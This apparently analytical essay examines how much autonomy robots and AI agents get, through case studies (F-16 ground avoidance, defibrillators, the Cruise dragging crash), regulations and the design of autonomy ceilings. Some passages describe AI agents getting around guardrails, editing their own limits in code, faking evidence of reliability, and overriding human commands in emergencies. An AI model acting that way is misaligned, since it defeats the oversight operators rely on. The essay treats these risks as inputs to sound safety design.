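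In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the jet out of the dive. He would have died if the system had needed his approval. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. That count has no comparison group, but the cause of each rescue is unusually clear, since an unconscious pilot heading for the ground cannot pull up himself.

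Implanted defibrillators have the best evidence, because doctors have tested them in randomised trials. The device monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a rhythm that could kill within minutes. In a trial published in 2002, Arthur Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,232 heart attack survivors with weakened hearts to receive a defibrillator or go without one. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of the patients with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without one.

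A later trial by Moss and colleagues (2012) shows how much the device's settings matter. Doctors had usually programmed defibrillators to act when the heart rate exceeded about 170 beats a minute, but some fast rhythms are harmless or stop by themselves. Among 1,500 patients, raising the threshold to 200 reduced the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. The doctor signs off in advance by choosing the threshold, and a poor choice can harm a patient many times. This resembles a system acting within set limits, where the limits are tested as carefully as the device.

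### What the successful systems share

All these systems went through years of testing before wide use. Waymo, for example, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. These systems also do much narrower jobs than a general-purpose robot would.

| System | Task | Operating domain | Usual safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Avoid or soften a collision | The road ahead of a moving car | Brake |
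| F-16 ground avoidance | Avoid hitting the ground | Flight over mapped terrain | Roll upright and climb |
| Defibrillator | Stop a lethal heart rhythm | One patient's heart | Pace or shock the heart |
| Driverless taxi | Drive passengers to an address | Approved streets in certain cities | Slow down and stop |
| General-purpose household robot | Whatever somebody asks | Any home | Depends on the task |

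The first three systems act only in an emergency, when doing nothing is usually worse. A driverless taxi is closer to a general-purpose robot, since it acts all the time and meets unfamiliar situations. But it has only one task, and it has a response that is right in most emergencies. That response can still go wrong, as it did in 2023 for Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

### The Cruise crash

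On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after such a collision to avoid blocking traffic, so it set off again with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, before stopping again.

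The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted to giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Pulling over is normally safe, but in the Cruise crash it caused much of the injury. No supervisor could have approved the braking in time. But once the car had stopped after hitting somebody, waiting would have had almost no downside, and a remote agent with a clear camera view might have refused to let it move. Waymo's car in Santa Monica did wait in its lane. The Cruise crash is therefore a good argument for requiring sign-off before a machine restarts after a collision, but not before every movement.

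It also exposes a weakness in any scheme that grants autonomy based on evidence. The company usually holds the evidence, and regulators can't judge a risk the company leaves out of its reports. A fixed ceiling depends less on the company's honesty.

### From driverless taxis to general-purpose robots

Driverless taxis are a counterexample to the claim that a person must approve every physical action a machine takes, no matter how strong the evidence that it is safe. They operate among people who haven't consented to the risk, can cause irreparable injuries and all run similar software, so most of the reasons for a fixed ceiling apply to them. Yet a rule that replaced them on surface streets with average human drivers would probably lead to more injuries.

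The evidence carries over poorly to an agent that can ask a robot to do anything. Waymo collected millions of miles on one task and still had trouble with construction zones when it added freeways. A robot with 500 tasks would need evidence for each, or a convincing argument that evidence about one applies to another. Its safe response also depends on the task, since it should put down a knife but keep hold of a resident.

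An operator can make a general-purpose robot more like the successful cases by separating the tasks it may do alone from those that need approval. The retailer might let its robot carry pallets without sign-off along two fenced aisles, at walking pace and with a safety controller that engineers have tested separately. The language model could choose among those trips but couldn't add other kinds of movement. Everything else the robot can do would still need approval. This sacrifices some flexibility but lets the retailer collect evidence about a task small enough to test.

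### How the law treats physical autonomy

No major law sets one maximum autonomy level for all physical machines. Some laws require a machine to act without sign-off, such as the European Union's rule that every new car sold since July 2024 must have automatic emergency braking. The main rules on autonomous machines combine oversight, evidence and limits on where a machine may operate.

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Main approach |
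|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Permits autonomy within a defined task and space, and requires supervision of mobile machines |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed | Requires human oversight, but rarely approval of each action |
| California's driverless-vehicle rules | In force | Permit autonomy on evidence, within approved conditions |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | In force | Permits autonomy on certain roads, up to a fixed speed and with a driver available |
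| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version | Requires human judgement and senior review, without a fixed ceiling |

### Machinery and AI in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation, which will replace a directive from 2006, has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that covers machines that learn. The control system must not make such a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine's own learning may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. A warehouse robot could therefore learn a quicker way to stack boxes, as long as it kept to its speed limit near people.

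Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function, and they must not run when it is off. The function must give a remote supervisor enough information to follow the machine's movements and send an alert when a dangerous situation needs the supervisor's attention. The supervisor can stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The regulation also requires such a machine either to work in an enclosed zone or to detect people and obstacles that it could endanger.

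These rules amount to monitoring within set limits. The regulation is looser than the CSA cap because the retailer's supervisor wouldn't have to approve each route. But it is also stricter in one way, because a manufacturer can't replace the physical safeguards with human approval. If a machine-learning component performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it before the product goes on sale.

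Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them safely. The degree of oversight should match the risk, the autonomy and the context. The article requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article therefore allows a robot to move without sign-off, provided that somebody can intervene effectively.

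These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also appear to largely remove machinery from the Act's direct scope. Under the compromise behind the amendments, machinery makers follow the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission can add AI requirements to it. For a warehouse robot, the supervision rules that apply from January 2027 would then matter more than Article 14.

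### Permits for driverless vehicles

California has allowed driverless testing and deployment since 2018 and adopted stricter rules in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a service. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The law firm Covington (2026) describes a more rigorous framework for permits, reporting and enforcement, which includes a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's utilities commission.

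The mileage minimum can't establish safety on its own. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. Showing with 95% confidence that a car's injury crash rate is no higher than the human rate would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. Most of the evidence before deployment therefore has to come from the safety case, and the regulator has to keep checking afterwards. The DMV can withdraw permission entirely, as in the Cruise suspension, or only for certain roads, as in the Waymo freeway ban.

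UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers automated lane keeping at SAE Level 3. It sets a ceiling on where and how fast the system may drive. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Once regulators were satisfied that cars could handle more, they raised it to 130 km/h, effective January 2023. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system must bring the car to a safe stop.

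### Weapons

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the department can change it without Congress. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define a single appropriate level or require a person to approve each target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input.

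Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The reviewers look for realistic testing, limits on time and area that match the commander's intentions, and a design that ends an engagement or prompts for further input if the weapon can't stay within those limits. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is an example. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

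The exemption for defensive weapons has the same rationale as emergency braking, since the ship could be lost while the crew waits for approval. But a missile defence system can mistake an airliner for an attacker, and the crew can't undo the shot. The directive leaves much of that risk to the judgement of the officers who decide when to switch the system on and which area of sky it may fire into.

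## Whether a ceiling should be impossible to configure

The Pentagon's deputy secretary can waive the review of an autonomous weapon, and under the CSA scheme an executive can accept the risk of exceeding the cap on physical actions. Both rules let someone inside the organisation make exceptions. A non-configurable ceiling removes that power from everyone who uses or operates the machine. Whether this is wise depends on who would otherwise raise the limit and how good their reasons would be.

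### Who can raise the limit

Someone can change almost any limit with enough effort. The practical choice is who can raise it, what they have to do, and who is likely to notice.

| Kind of limit | Who can raise it | What they have to do | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free setting | Anyone with an administrator's login | Change a value on a settings page | Perhaps nobody, unless someone reads the log |
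| Setting with executive approval | An administrator, once a named executive agrees | Make a case and get a signature | The executive and the auditors |
| Limit changed only by a new release | The manufacturer | Change the code, test it and publish it | Customers, insurers and regulators who follow the releases |
| Limit in hardware | Someone with the machine and the parts | Replace a motor or a controller | Anyone who inspects the machine |

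Reavis proposes a graded version of executive approval. A business owner could authorise a system at CSA Level 1, a manager and the security team would sign off on Level 2, a review board might decide on Level 3, and an executive would have to authorise Level 4 and accept the risk in writing. This works only if the software requires the executive's own login. Otherwise, an administrator can change the level freely and ask for the signature later.

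A hardware limit is the hardest to raise, but it suits some restrictions better than others. A weak motor limits a robot's force regardless of what the software commands. It can't enforce a rule that a supervisor must approve a trip, although a switch that she has to hold down while the robot moves would nearly do so.

Designers often call a ceiling "hard" or "fixed" even when somebody in the organisation can still raise it. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a grant sets a ceiling that no evidence about the agent's competence or record can raise while it runs, but the user can raise it by issuing a new grant. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a "hard ceiling" on what a customer-facing agent may do alone, such as the largest refund it may pay. Reviewers independent of the agent's development team set the amount, and anything larger goes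 to a human approver. The first ceiling is fixed for the agent and the second for its developers, but both are configurable because the user or the reviewers can change them in the normal course of work.

With open-source software, the owner can change even a limit written into the code. If a line in the source sets the highest level for physical actions at 1, a programmer can change it to 3 and rebuild the program, perhaps in a few minutes. The fixed value still helps somewhat, because nobody can change it with a careless click and an inspector can find out that the program no longer matches the manufacturer's published version. The robot could also refuse to run any software that the manufacturer hasn't digitally signed, but then its owner couldn't fix an ordinary bug either. A coding agent with access to the source could make the same edit as the programmer, so the limit has to be stored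 where the agent can't change it.

### Why an organisation might want its hands tied

The simplest reason to make a ceiling impossible to configure is that people enter wrong values. Suppose a retailer has 120 autonomy settings and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 70% (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). If the software rejects any value above the robot's ceiling, a retailer's mistake can still make the robot ask for approval too often, but it can't let the robot move without approval. The manufacturer can make mistakes too, and an error in its fixed value would affect every customer at once. But the manufacturer has only one value to check, so it can check that value thoroughly.

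A non-configurable ceiling also holds if somebody steals the administrator's password. To raise the limit, the thief would have to break into the manufacturer's release system. This leaves attackers with one target instead of many, but that target is far more valuable, so the manufacturer has to guard it accordingly.

A ceiling that can't be configured is also easier to audit. An inspector who finds the official version on a robot knows its ceiling, and the version history shows what the ceiling was last month. A settings page shows only the current value, which a manager may have lowered that morning because she knew the inspector was coming. The inspector would have to trust the log to find out.

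Commercial pressure is probably the most important reason to make a ceiling impossible to configure. A warehouse manager with lorries waiting and two supervisors off sick in December has a strong incentive to let the robots move unsupervised for a week. If nothing goes wrong, she has little reason to restore the limit, and the manager of the next warehouse will ask for the same exception. Many Claude Code users similarly stopped approving actions individually.

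Manufacturers are under commercial pressure too. A customer who wants 500 robots may demand a version with a higher limit. But the manufacturer has to make the change in a product that other people can examine, while the manager can make hers alone.

### The argument against full autonomy

A stronger argument is that some levels should be unavailable to everybody. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides agents into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Over the next three levels, the model gains control first of which branch the program takes, then of how it uses its tools, and then of whether it carries on to another step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

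Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face reviewed products, industry surveys and earlier research, and considered how each level affects 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. They found that more autonomy can improve efficiency and assistance but increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. Actions that look safe individually can be harmful in combination, and an agent might design a process that gets around a guardrail. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block, for example, all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a way to communicate that they didn't anticipate. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms.

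How convincing the claim is depends on what counts as full autonomy. Their summary of the levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary coding assistants, and those plainly have benefits. Elsewhere they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code *beyond predefined constraints*. The claim is much more plausible under that definition, because it excludes a coding assistant confined to a sandbox.

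Mitchell and colleagues' historical example is a false alarm in which US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. (The paper dates the false alarm to 1980, but the news report it cites is about a scare in 1979.) The case is a strong reason to keep people in charge of decisions that could kill millions, but it is little evidence about robots that move pallets. People caught the error because they could check other instruments, which a supervisor with a single camera feed can't do.

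The argument therefore supports a non-configurable ceiling at the top of a scale, but not one as low as CSA Level 1, because Mitchell and colleagues think semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits. The argument is also a reason to put the ceiling outside any code the agent can alter, since they worry most about an agent overriding its own limits.

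LEA has a ceiling of this kind. Eide and Holt call the missing route to LEA A5 "a governance feature, not an oversight". An operator can't reach A5 by lowering a threshold or finding a lenient reviewer, because there are no conditions to meet. Since the route is missing because of the evidence available today, a later edition could add one without contradicting this one.

### What a fixed ceiling gets wrong

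The people who write a ceiling can't foresee every situation in which it will apply. Mirsky argues that machines should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler's command to go forward would take them into traffic. She outlines five steps from earlier work with Peter Stone. The machine keeps a standing goal, such as its user's safety. It interprets the immediate instruction, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether the plan fits both the instruction and the standing goal. If it doesn't, the machine proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

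A ceiling still allows most of this. The guide dog that stays where it is and a robot that declines an unsafe order are both doing less than they are permitted to do. But Mirsky also considers a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosive materials away from a fire, and a driverless car that exceeds its speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. A non-configurable ceiling would prevent both actions, because they require the machines to exceed their limits.

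A general permission to break limits probably wouldn't make these cases safer. If a faulty smoke sensor or a forged alarm misled the robot about the fire, it could carry explosives into a car park full of people who had just evacuated. The warehouse could instead authorise an evacuation route in advance, with a speed limit and a safe place to leave the load. That would handle the emergencies somebody had anticipated. For the rest, the owner has to decide whether letting the robot improvise would do more good than harm, and nobody has the data to show that it would.

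A fixed ceiling can also become too strict as technology improves. Regulators raised the speed limit for automated lane keeping once cars could handle higher speeds, but a robot manufacturer might take two years to reach a similar decision, and its customers would lose the benefit in the meantime. If the manufacturer went out of business, the old limit would stay in place for as long as the robots lasted. Some ceilings would cause deaths from the first day, such as one that required approval for automatic emergency braking or a defibrillator's shock.

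Owners who find a limit unreasonable may install unofficial software that removes it. That software may also lack other safeguards, and the robot may no longer receive the manufacturer's security fixes. A strict ceiling could therefore lead the most impatient owners to run the least safe robots.

A fixed ceiling can also make careful owners overconfident. "Hard cap: a person approves every action" describes what the software does, but the person may approve the wrong thing. A buyer who takes the cap as proof of safety may spend less on fences, sensors and training.

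### Letting each organisation decide

In January 2026, Reavis asked whether any AI should have CSA Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions, physical systems or actions that could cause irreversible harm. He suggested that this might be inadvisable, but left each organisation to decide based on its risk tolerance. The executive exception in version 2.0 also largely leaves the decision to the organisation.

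The best argument for this position is that organisations know their own sites. Zheng and colleagues give unmanned manufacturing as an example of C5 capability, which would make a system eligible for AAL A5, although they don't describe such a factory in operation. In a sealed plant with no workers, requiring a person to approve every movement would defeat the purpose of the plant and protect hardly anyone except the technician who enters to repair a conveyor and, in a chemical plant, the people who live downwind.

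ExxonMobil's decisions suggest that an organisation can be strict without a fixed ceiling. It limits its oil-field assistant to giving advice, and Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at AAL A3 or below. But ExxonMobil is a large company with trained risk advisers, two years into a review process, and a firm with 20 employees and one robot may have no such advisers.

Reavis's position is also more convincing for an organisation's own money and data than for machines that work near outsiders, who haven't accepted the risk.

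### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules, such as "no robot may enter this aisle without approval", and standards, such as "robots may enter when it is reasonably safe". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by whether the law's content is decided before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, when a court judges what they did, as with a standard.

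A rule costs more to write than a standard, because the lawmaker has to investigate in advance, but less to use, because people don't each have to work out what it means for their own case. Rules therefore tend to be the better choice when the same situation arises often. Suppose a safety assessment costs a robot manufacturer £500,000, and each customer would have to pay £20,000 for its own. The manufacturer's assessment is cheaper once there are more than 25 customers. With 1,000 customers, separate assessments would cost £20 million in total, and many customers would probably skip them.

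Kaplow also separates this question from how detailed a law should be. Rules can be detailed and standards crude, although people often complain that rules cover too much or too little. This weakens the complaint that a fixed ceiling takes no account of context. A ceiling of "approval for every physical action" is crude because "physical" is a poor proxy for dangerous. A manufacturer could instead fix a more detailed rule in the robot's code, requiring approval unless the robot is inside a closed fence and moving at less than 0.3 metres a second. That ceiling would also be impossible to configure, but it would take account of the most relevant facts about the site.

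The analogy has limits. A court that applies a standard after an accident can award damages to a delivery driver whose foot was crushed, but it can't undo the injury. The prospect of damages may make the retailer careful beforehand, provided it expects to be found out and can afford to pay. A standard also lets the manager slant the facts in her favour, since she knows more about the aisle than anyone who might later question her.

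### A break-even point for 1,000 robots

Whether to allow exceptions depends on how often people would make good ones. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 identical warehouse robots at different sites, all limited to the level at which a person approves the robot's plan. Suppose also that 200 owners would raise the limit if they could do so freely.

In an invented example, a justified increase in autonomy saves £10,000 a year in supervisors' time and adds no danger. An unjustified increase saves nothing and adds a 2% chance per year of a serious injury. If such an injury is valued at £2 million, the expected harm is £40,000 a year.

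| Unjustified increases | Yearly benefit of the justified ones | Expected yearly harm from the others | Net effect of a free setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (20 of 200) | £1.8 million | £0.8 million | +£1.0 million |
| 20% (40 of 200) | £1.6 million | £1.6 million | 0 |
| 30% (60 of 200) | £1.4 million | £2.4 million | −£1.0 million |

The free setting does more good than harm if fewer than one in five increases are unjustified. If a justified increase is worth *B* and an unjustified one costs *H*, the break-even share of unjustified increases is *B* / (*B* + *H*). Here that is 10,000 / 50,000, or 20%, regardless of the number of robots.

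The result is very sensitive to the chance of injury. If an unjustified increase adds a risk of 0.2% a year, *H* falls to £4,000 and the break-even share rises to 71%. At 10% a year, *H* is £200,000 and the share falls to about 5%. It would take a long time to learn from experience which figure is right. With 40 unjustified increases at a 2% risk each, the manufacturer should expect 0.8 serious injuries a year, so there is about a 45% chance of a year with none, which owners could easily take as proof that they had been right.

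The calculation also treats a pound saved by the owner as equal to a pound's worth of injury to a worker. Doubling the weight given to harm to people who didn't choose the risk would lower the break-even share from 20% to 11%.

The risk that owners will install modified software weakens the case for a fixed ceiling. If 30% of increases in autonomy are unjustified, a fixed ceiling is worth £1 million a year more than a setting owners can change freely. That advantage would disappear if 20 of the 200 frustrated owners installed modified software, at an expected net loss of £50,000 each.

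Executive approval can do better than either a free setting or a fixed ceiling if the executive can tell good requests from bad ones. This example keeps the unjustified share at 30% and assumes that each review costs £1,000 and that the executive approves 80% of justified requests and rejects 80% of unjustified ones. The justified increases then bring in £1.12 million, the unjustified ones that get through cost £0.48 million, and the reviews cost £0.2 million. The net gain is £0.44 million, compared with a loss of £1 million for the free setting and zero for the fixed ceiling.

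The review has to reject at least 62% of the unjustified requests to do better than the fixed ceiling. Nobody seems to have measured how well executives do this. People who review an agent's individual actions have caught anywhere from 14% to 76% of the bad ones, depending on the study and what they could see. An executive has more time for each request but hears mostly from the manager who wants it granted. The case for a non-configurable ceiling is therefore strongest where a wrong exception could maim somebody and no independent reviewer is available. It is weak where errors do little damage or where the organisation has shown, perhaps with planted requests, that its reviewers turn down the bad ones.

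### Review dates

Several compromises are meant to keep the protection of a fixed ceiling while reducing its drawbacks. For example, a manufacturer could commit to reviewing the ceiling every year and publishing the reasons for its decision. If it missed the date, the old ceiling should stay in force so that the limit couldn't lapse by oversight.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reject a time limit on their position because some of their arguments don't expire. They define fully autonomous AI as a system that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. One of their twelve arguments is that AI trained on human data picks up human faults such as prejudice and deception, which have persisted across generations. A review date may also suggest that the ceiling is bound to rise, and give customers a date around which to lobby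 for a higher one.

This objection is stronger against reviewing a ban on full autonomy than against reviewing the ceiling on a pallet robot. Adewumi and colleagues themselves leave the form of oversight to developers and others involved in each use. Some of their arguments also depend on present technology. For example, they consider it unlikely that anyone can completely remove bias while models learn from data as they do now, but the way models learn could change. A review could also lower the limit after a bad year, which would be just as useful as raising it.

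### Release on published evidence

A manufacturer could instead publish a threshold for evidence and promise to raise the ceiling once the evidence meets it. LEA's conditions for promotion, though unvalidated, show what such a threshold might look like. Publishing the threshold early makes it harder to lower when a large customer is waiting.

Evidence for raising a limit usually comes from someone who wants it raised. Cruise's report to the regulator, for example, omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An agent may be able to produce misleading evidence too. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* therefore treats evidence as a way to judge reliability, not as a defence against an adversary. Evidence can move an agent up and down below its ceiling but can't raise the ceiling. The ceiling is meant to hold even if an agent does the worst it can, and a single way of faking the evidence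 would be enough to defeat a check that relied on it.

The same paper also points out that an agent can't demonstrate skill with a tool it isn't allowed to use. A robot that has always waited for approval has no record of moving without it. The manufacturer would need trial sites where the higher level was allowed, with fences or trained staff to contain the danger. Even then, severe injuries would be so rare that the trials couldn't rule them out.

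### Narrower exempt classes

A ceiling blocks less useful work if it exempts actions that can't cause serious harm. The manufacturer might let a robot move on its own in a closed cell, or exempt any arm whose motors are too weak to injure a person. These exemptions cover the toy arm and much of the unmanned factory, and an engineer can check whether each one applies.

But the facts can change after the check, for instance if someone props open the cell door. Exempt actions can also add up to something harmful. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* addresses this for payments with a rolling limit on the total. A rolling limit is harder to define for physical actions. Ten individually harmless moves might leave ten pallets in front of a fire exit, and no running total of weight or distance would reveal it. A short list of exemptions whose conditions sensors can verify, such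 as a closed door, is safer than a long list that depends on the owner's description of the site.

### A two-person emergency override

Two named people could be allowed to lift the ceiling together for a short time. Suppose a burst pipe is flooding the warehouse, and 200 pallets of medical supplies have to leave the floor within an hour. A person approving every trip separately would have 18 seconds for each. Instead, the site manager and the safety officer each enter their own code, the robots move without further approval for 60 minutes, and the limit then returns automatically. A thief would need both codes, and the manufacturer could receive a notice of every use.

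The override can't help when it would matter most, such as when somebody is about to be crushed, because there is no time to find two people. If the emergency lasts all day, there is time to bring in more supervisors instead. The override helps only in emergencies between these extremes, and a flooded building full of hurrying staff is a bad place to let robots move with less supervision. Requiring a second person may not add much protection. If each person would wrongly agree one time in ten, and they judge independently, both will wrongly agree one time in a hundred. If the safety officer simply trusts the manager, the rate stays at one in ten.

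Strictly speaking, a ceiling with an override is configurable, since two people at the site can raise it. A manufacturer that offers one should say so. It should also count how often customers use the override, because a warehouse that uses it every December is treating it as a regular seasonal setting.

### Lowering without raising

The compromise with the smallest drawbacks fixes only the maximum level. Users can lower the robot's level at any time but cannot raise it above the ceiling. Reavis suggests that software could also lower an agent's level, for instance from CSA Level 3 to Level 1 during a security incident.

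It matters a great deal whether the lower level is permanent. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes a control system that may tighten an agent's limits or leave them alone, but never relax them. If it can't tighten them any further, it stops the agent. The paper acknowledges the drawback that an outside operator has to intervene if the system has tightened too much. A false alarm overnight could leave a care home's robot unable to deliver breakfast until someone with the authority to loosen its limits arrived. Staff who had been through that might hesitate to lower the level again, even when they should.

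That is a good objection to a level that can only go down, but answering it doesn't require a higher ceiling. The user can be allowed to restore the earlier level, as long as it is at or below the fixed maximum. A warehouse supervisor could then require approval of every move after a rack collapsed, and let the robot go back to carrying out approved plans once the aisle was clear. If the software had lowered the level because of an incident, someone should find out what happened before the supervisor restored it. If the robot was holding something when the level dropped, it would still need permission to put it down safely.
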